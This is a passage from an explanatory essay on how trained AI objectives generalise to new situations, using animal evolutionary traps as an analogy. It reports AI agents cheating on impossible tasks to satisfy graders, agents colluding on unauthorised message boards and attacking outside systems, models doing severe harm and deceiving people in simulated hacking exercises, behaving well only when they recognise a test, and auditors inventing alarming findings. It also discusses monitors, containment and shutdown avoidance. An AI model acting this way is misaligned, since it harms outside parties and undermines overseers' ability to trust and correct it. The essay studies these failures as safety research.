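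The agents clearly showed a preference, since they could have reported that an impossible task was impossible. A passing score may also have been a cue. It normally goes with completing the task, but it can't when the task is impossible. The agents acted on what they thought a grader wanted, as the later versions of o3 did in the experiment by Højmark and colleagues.

It is harder to tell whether the options were new. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, so at least the communication was not new in July. If some of those agents earned reward by cheating together, faulty rewards in training would explain much of what happened that month. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

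Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face episode, again with a task that had no honest solution. The model that Qi and colleagues had trained in environments where it could cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs. None of the eight ordinary Claude models that Anthropic tested, including Mythos 5, did so. This makes learned cheating a plausible cause of the July attack, but the evidence is indirect because OpenAI's agents were different models with different training.

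### How often do new situations go well?

Eight models that leave a simulated company alone are as relevant as one that attacks it. Good behaviour is studied less, for much the same reason that biologists write more about mayflies killed by evolutionary traps than about those that survive. After the incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other cases as severe. This suggests that attacks this severe have been rare, but it doesn't show how often models behave well when they could attack, because in most of those records a model would have had no similar opportunity.

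Anthropic also built simulated hacking exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. It counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5, 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1, and 12% for Sonnet 5.

These rates are probably higher than in an ordinary test, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The two newer models also did severe harm only when they had written, correctly, that the situation was simulated. A model that acts recklessly when it thinks it is in a simulation is still dangerous, as the incidents showed, but we can't infer from these runs how often it would act that way on the real internet.

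Developers can train a model to stop when a task can't be done. Anthropic makes a normally solvable task impossible and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get round the obstacle. These tasks work like the misplaced coins in CoinRun, because they add situations where persistence and the intended objective call for different behaviour. Anthropic had early versions of them while training Mythos 5 but left them out of the released model's training. It worried that they made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them more usable.

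Anthropic later compared the two courses of training from a common starting point. A grader scored how selectively the models read evidence in new simulated scenarios, from 1 (best) to 10. The average score was about 5.2 at the starting point, 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 for a version trained with more of the added tasks. Anthropic now thinks leaving those tasks out was a mistake.

Some of the improvement was unplanned. Anthropic had not been tracking this kind of selective reasoning closely before the incidents, but on the same scale Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6, while most older models scored between 4 and 6. The effects of training the models for other purposes had apparently carried over to scenarios that were not in their training.

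Anthropic had not foreseen the incidents from its pre-release tests. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

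## Can the generalization of a trained objective be predicted?

Developers can't test a model in every situation it will meet, so they have to infer how it will behave in the rest. As with the mayflies at the road, the quality of the forecast depends on what the forecaster knows. She may know only how the model behaved in training, or she may also know how its developers trained it or which cue it follows.

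### Behaviour in training

One of Langosco and colleagues' agents learned to reach a yellow line and then preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as if it had learned to pursue colour rather than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to find out why. They noticed that the original test was flawed because the game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which made the lines invisible about half the time but the gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew both objects, simplified the maze and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the mazes it trains on.

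When these agents had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem. But when the line was green, many chose the line while others still chose the gem. They had all learned the training task, so no one could have predicted from their success at it which agent would choose which object.

This happens because the agents see digital pictures, which store red, green and blue separately, and yellow is red and green together. An agent can therefore find a yellow line by looking for either red or green, and both work in training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the agents that looked for red later chose the yellow gem over the green line, while those that looked for green chose the line. This fits the data fairly well but not completely. An agent's preference between a red and a green line accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the gem to a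 red line.

"Colour or shape?" was therefore the wrong question, because it was based on how a person would divide up the objects. Robertson and Blumstein's advice to start from an animal's *Umwelt*, the world as the animal perceives it, applies here too.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one of the capable agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If a preference appears in one of every 500 training runs, a researcher who trains 100 agents has about an 82% chance of never seeing it (0.998¹⁰⁰).

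These were tiny networks in a toy maze, but Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, found something similar in a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B. Zhong trained the model 60 times from the same starting point, on the same prompts in the same order, and let it choose its own reward after each answer. The original model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. The trained versions gave identities ranging from Llama-3, another company's model, to the Guardian Angel of China. This probably exaggerates how much chance matters in ordinary training. Each run generated its own rewards, so small early differences could compound, whereas developers normally use the same scoring throughout.

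Prediction is harder for larger models because quite different motives can produce the same behaviour. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that could pass a coding test by writing in the expected answers but refrains because a grader would probably catch it. In training, it looks just like a model that never considered cheating. The two may behave differently once the first model concludes that nobody is checking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of a family of simple motives that fit training as well as any motive can, though it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

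### What the training history adds

Simulated histories helped researchers predict which calls túngara frogs would prefer. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make similar predictions for artificial agents. They trained 298 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Some agents had a single goal, such as a red cross, and others had a second goal after the first. Brown and Young then tested every agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, and counted how often it reached each object first. One of the colours and two of the shapes had never been part of a goal.

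The preferences were orderly, although nothing in training required it. Brown and Young used some of each agent's choices to give every object a single score. For the 108 agents trained without distracting objects in the maze, these scores correctly predicted the more frequently chosen object in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco's agent had seemed to show.

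To predict preferences from the training history alone, Brown and Young assumed that each colour and shape has a value and that an object's value is the sum of its features' values. In their model, training raises the values of the goal's features until the goal's total value is high enough for the agent to pursue it reliably, and more noticeable features gain value faster.

Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Training stops raising values once the goal's shape and colour are worth 9 in total, and a shape gains value twice as fast as a colour. An agent trained to find red crosses ends up with a value of 6 for crosses and 3 for red. If it is then trained to find red rings, they are already worth 3 because they are red. Training adds the remaining 6 points, 4 to rings and 2 to red.

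| Feature | After red crosses | After red crosses, then red rings | After red rings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Ring | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Red | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The agent with two goals prefers a blue cross to a blue ring, although its latest training rewarded rings. A forecaster who knew only about the latest training would get this wrong. Brown and Young's real agents showed both effects behind this result: values from the first goal persisted, and a feature that the two goals shared kept the agents from valuing the new feature as highly.

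Brown and Young's full model uses the same 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents. After they fitted it only to agents with one goal, it predicted the preferences of agents with two goals better than random guessing did, and better than a version that considered only the last goal. A version that included both goals but not their order did nearly as well. The fitting used no data from the two-goal agents, but Brown and Young already had that data. They also trained each agent with only one random seed. They argue that the many similar training histories partly make up for this, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that some of the remaining error is due to chance and could not be predicted from any training history.

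#### How a trait spreads

Since language models have no short list of colours and shapes to track, researchers can instead pick a trait, such as flattery or reasoning about the grader, and ask what makes it more common during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several organisations, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that aims to measure the training pressures that change how often a trait appears. Its purpose is to let researchers test arguments that have mostly been verbal.

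Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, address much the same question with an equation from evolutionary biology. George Price published it in 1970 to describe how selection changes the average value of a trait. For a trait that anyone can read off a model's answers, it reduces to

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers that show the trait tend to gain probability. Traits measured inside the network need a second term, because the same answer may score differently after the network has changed.

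Suppose a model answers arithmetic questions and a user suggests an answer each time. The model follows the suggestion in 40 of 100 answers and is right in 30 of those. It is also right in 30 of the other 60. Training rewards only correctness, and one step multiplies the probability of every right answer by 1.2 and of every wrong one by 0.7. Answers that follow the suggestion then make up 30 × 1.2 + 10 × 0.7 = 43 of every 100. The covariance between following the suggestion and the multiplier is 0.43 − 0.40 = 0.03, which equals the increase in the share of answers that follow it. The model has become more inclined to follow suggestions, although training did not reward it for doing so.

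Soubki and colleagues ran such an experiment on a small language model. They varied how often the suggestions were right in training, rewarded only correct answers, and then tested the model with suggestions that were always wrong. Models whose training suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. The wrong suggestions hardly influenced models whose training suggestions had been right 10% or 25% of the time. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, so there was nothing to gain from following it. If the models could have worked out the sums themselves, those that followed the wrong suggestions were in a trap.

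The equation accounted for the changes almost perfectly, but Soubki and colleagues stress that it describes changes after they happen and does not forecast them. Calculating ω requires the model as it is after the training step, when a researcher could simply measure the trait. To forecast a whole training run, a researcher would also need to know how the covariance will change as the model learns.

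#### Does variety protect?

Van der Weij and colleagues' framework makes one prediction about future training, that more varied training with the same amount of computing should favour strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

*Physics of RL* explores the reasoning with a toy model. On each attempt, the system either thinks about what the grader wants or uses a method specific to the task. When an approach succeeds, the system uses it more and gets better at it with practice. What it learns in one environment partly carries over to others.

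With a budget of 10,000 attempts in a single environment, a task-specific method could get nearly all the practice, and it may become so good that thinking about the grader offers no advantage. If the same budget is spread over 1,000 environments, each gets only ten attempts. A method that works in just one environment then gets at most ten attempts' worth of practice, while working out what graders want can improve across all of them. In the simulations, reward-seeking came to dominate when there were enough environments, and the rarer it was at the start, the more environments this took.

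This result depends on assumptions that the post calls strong and unrealistic. Reward-seeking has to give better results on average to begin with, and carry over between environments at least as well as task-specific skills do. The model also assumes that getting better at a task doesn't make reward-seeking more effective. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic carries over widely too, so varied training should also favour skills that developers want.

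Biologists usually expect prey with a varied past to cope better with new predators, and moving the coin in a few training levels helped Langosco's agents. Variety removes rules that fail in some of the situations and favours rules based on what all the situations share. Predators may share the smell of digested meat, and avoiding it makes prey safer. But training environments share a grader, so a model that learns to satisfy graders will do well in all of them and may behave differently when there is no grader.

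The evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. In the contrasting-beliefs experiment, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment as a course project on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce it, but the replication can't determine whether that was the reason.

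Even complete access to the training data may not be enough to predict what a model will learn from it. Developers often train a model on example answers written by another model, its "teacher". In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) investigated three unwanted traits in Google's Gemini: expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived scenario. Filtering out examples with an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. For date confusion and blackmail, they found small sets of prompts where using a different teacher's answers removed the trait, but dropping the prompts did not. The traits seem to spread through something in the teacher's answers that nobody has yet identified.

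### Finding the cue

Biologists could predict that solar panels would attract mayflies because they knew that mayflies look for polarized light. With AI, researchers can try to find the cue by inspecting the system itself. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues build agents that act on concepts an expert can inspect. If an agent was trained to reach a coin that was always beside a wall, an expert might notice that it was heading for the wall instead of the coin before anyone moved the coin.

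Large language models don't come with such a list of concepts, so researchers look for patterns of activity inside them, called features, that may correspond to concepts. Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 features while training a model on arithmetic word problems. Before training, they picked five features that tended to be active in correct answers, five that tended to be active in wrong ones, and five with no clear link to either. The first five generally became more active and the second five less active, while the others stayed near their starting levels overall. Most of the change happened in the first five of 20 training steps.

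This comes closer to a forecast, since a measurement made before training indicated the direction of later changes, though not their size. But a developer who wants to anticipate a trap needs to know what the features mean, which the researchers didn't need to know. They also froze the part of the network they were measuring. In normal training, a concept's internal representation can shift, so a measurement that is accurate at the start may be wrong by the end.

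#### Searching for what a model favours most

Brown and Young used unfamiliar shapes to test how agents' preferences extended to new options. The darkest trays of oil beside the Hudson's tributaries had much the same purpose, since they polarized light more strongly than any river. In Brown and Young's fitted model, training on diamonds also made agents value circles about a third as much as diamonds, although circles were never a goal. Training on crosses made agents value circles less.

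With a neural network, a researcher can go further and use an algorithm to search for the input that produces the strongest response. The algorithm starts with any input, makes a small change, keeps it if the model's score rises, and repeats this thousands of times. The result may reveal a hidden preference, as a beer bottle did in jewel beetles. But such an extensive search also finds inputs that would never occur in a real situation, another case of extremal Goodhart. The highest-scoring inputs can therefore help a researcher identify possible failures, but not estimate how likely they are.

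Automated audits search in a similar way, using conversations instead of pictures. One model, the auditor, puts another through many scenarios and looks for worrying behaviour. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) tried to train better auditors on target models with hidden behaviours written into their instructions. Rewarding an auditor for concerning findings taught it to manufacture alarming ones, and rewarding it for detecting the hidden behaviour taught it to announce conclusions it hadn't established.

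A different reward worked better, in which a judge compared two investigations of the same target. Half of the training taught the auditor not to raise false alarms. The resulting auditor, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 72.7 for audit quality and 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. The much larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0 for audit quality.

These scores measure how well an auditor finds something that researchers have hidden. They are weaker evidence of how well it would find a preference that nobody planted or suspects. Rosu and Wang also cite AuditBench, a 2026 study in which the auditing systems that developers use largely failed against targets that researchers had trained to resist detection.

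#### When the model knows it is a test

All these measurements assume that a model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Suppose a model gets through 1,000 tests without doing any harm. If the tests are a fair sample of real use, its true rate of harm is probably below about 0.3%, because at a higher rate there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no harm. Now suppose the model recognises 900 of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 100 are informative, and they rule out only rates above about 3%. If it recognises all 1,000, we learn nothing about how it behaves at other times.

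The developers usually don't know how many tests the model recognised. They can look for remarks about tests in its written reasoning, but a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. More realistic tests would help, and Rosu and Wang note that automated auditors often produce unrealistic ones. Training raised their best auditor's realism score from 4.6 to 14.0, about the same as the 13.1 scored by Opus 4.6. Realism alone can't solve the problem, because the Claude models that broke into real companies' systems mistook a real situation for a test.

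METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, has tried to judge how much confidence such evidence deserves. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved the report in places. METR was more critical in October 2026, when it reviewed the section on misalignment in Anthropic's later risk report. That review considered Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026.

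METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's main reason for reassurance will weaken as models become more capable, even if their objectives stay the same.

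### Precautions for when prediction fails

If developers can't predict what a system will do with a new option, they can try to make the system cautious. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, proposes that a robot should treat the reward its designer wrote down as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a definitive statement of it.

In their example, a designer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. She tests it on maps without lava, so she never thinks to mention lava. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) gives a compact statement of the idea. A reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass squares on a path. Alice is likely to choose weights that produce good behaviour on the training maps. By Bayes' rule,

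P(true reward | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

Rewards that differ only in the value they assign to lava would make the robot behave identically on maps without lava. Alice's choice is equally likely under all of them, so the robot can't learn anything about lava from her choice.

Suppose the target is worth 10 points and each square of dirt is worth −1. A short path to the target crosses two squares of dirt and two of lava, while a long one crosses six squares of dirt. The robot assigns equal probability to each square of lava being worth 5, 0 or −5.

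| Path | Lava worth 5 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth −5 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 18 | 8 | −2 | 8 | −2 |
| Long | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A robot that took Alice's reward literally would give lava a reward of 0 and take the short path. A robot that was unsure about lava but acted on the average of its estimates would do the same. Only a robot that is both unsure and averse to risk takes the long way round. In the researchers' simulations, such a robot avoided the lava even when Alice had given it no category for lava and it had to work from raw observations.

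If the "lava" is only red paint, the cautious robot loses 4 points every time it goes round, and if each "lava" square is worth 5 points, it loses 14. The robot then resembles the prairie-chickens that avoided good grassland. If every plan involved something unfamiliar, a robot that always assumed the worst might do nothing. The method also requires the robot to recognise that something was absent from training.

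Doubt can be useful even about things that training included. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with their beliefs about how to get it. For example, a manager who wants clean floors might reward a robot for mopping, and the robot might then keep mopping floors that are already clean.

Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, argues that uncertainty about what people want may no longer be the main difficulty. She used to worry that a robot told to tidy a room would knock down a house of cards because it lacked the information that people cared about it. Language models have that information, but she now worries that developers have no reliable way to turn it into a model's objective. She thinks they should train models to ask for human oversight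 of important decisions, though this takes people's time and still requires the model to identify which decisions are important.

#### Fewer options

Developers can also keep dangerous options out of reach, much as conservationists try to keep animals away from a trap. As long as the barrier holds, they don't need to predict what the model would prefer. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out the company's new measures. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

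OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. A model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The model's options therefore grow in steps, and reviewers can look for traps at each step. But they still have to judge how the model will use options it hasn't had before.

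All this slows the work down, and a model without the internet can't learn to use it under realistic conditions. Monitoring also takes staff time. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI halts a flagged process if its staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Suppose a company runs 10,000 harmless jobs a day and its monitor wrongly flags 1% of them. At up to half an hour each, checking those 100 false alarms would take staff up to 50 hours. A less sensitive monitor would save much of that time but miss more real cases.

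#### Correction afterwards

If a bad preference comes to light after all, developers can retrain the model. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows the unwanted trait:

new reward = task reward − λ × trait score

λ sets the weight of the penalty on the trait relative to the task. If λ is too low, the trait may continue to spread, and if it is too high, the model may stop producing useful answers that happen to resemble the trait. The penalty applies only to what the scoring detects, so training may reward the model for showing the trait in ways the scoring misses.

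Dragan argues that a model that believed it was doing what people wanted would have no reason to hide its actions, so people would have plenty of chances to correct it. But a model that pursues a goal it knows people would object to has a reason to deceive them and avoid being switched off, which makes it harder to correct.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, try to remove the second of these reasons. They propose training agents to have preferences only between courses of action that last equally long. Such an agent would still prefer a productive hour to a wasted one, but it would have no preference between running for one hour and running for two. It should therefore be unwilling to give anything up to delay its own shutdown. But the agent would learn this lack of preference in training, so developers would have to predict whether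 the lack of preference will persist when the agent discovers a new way to avoid shutdown.
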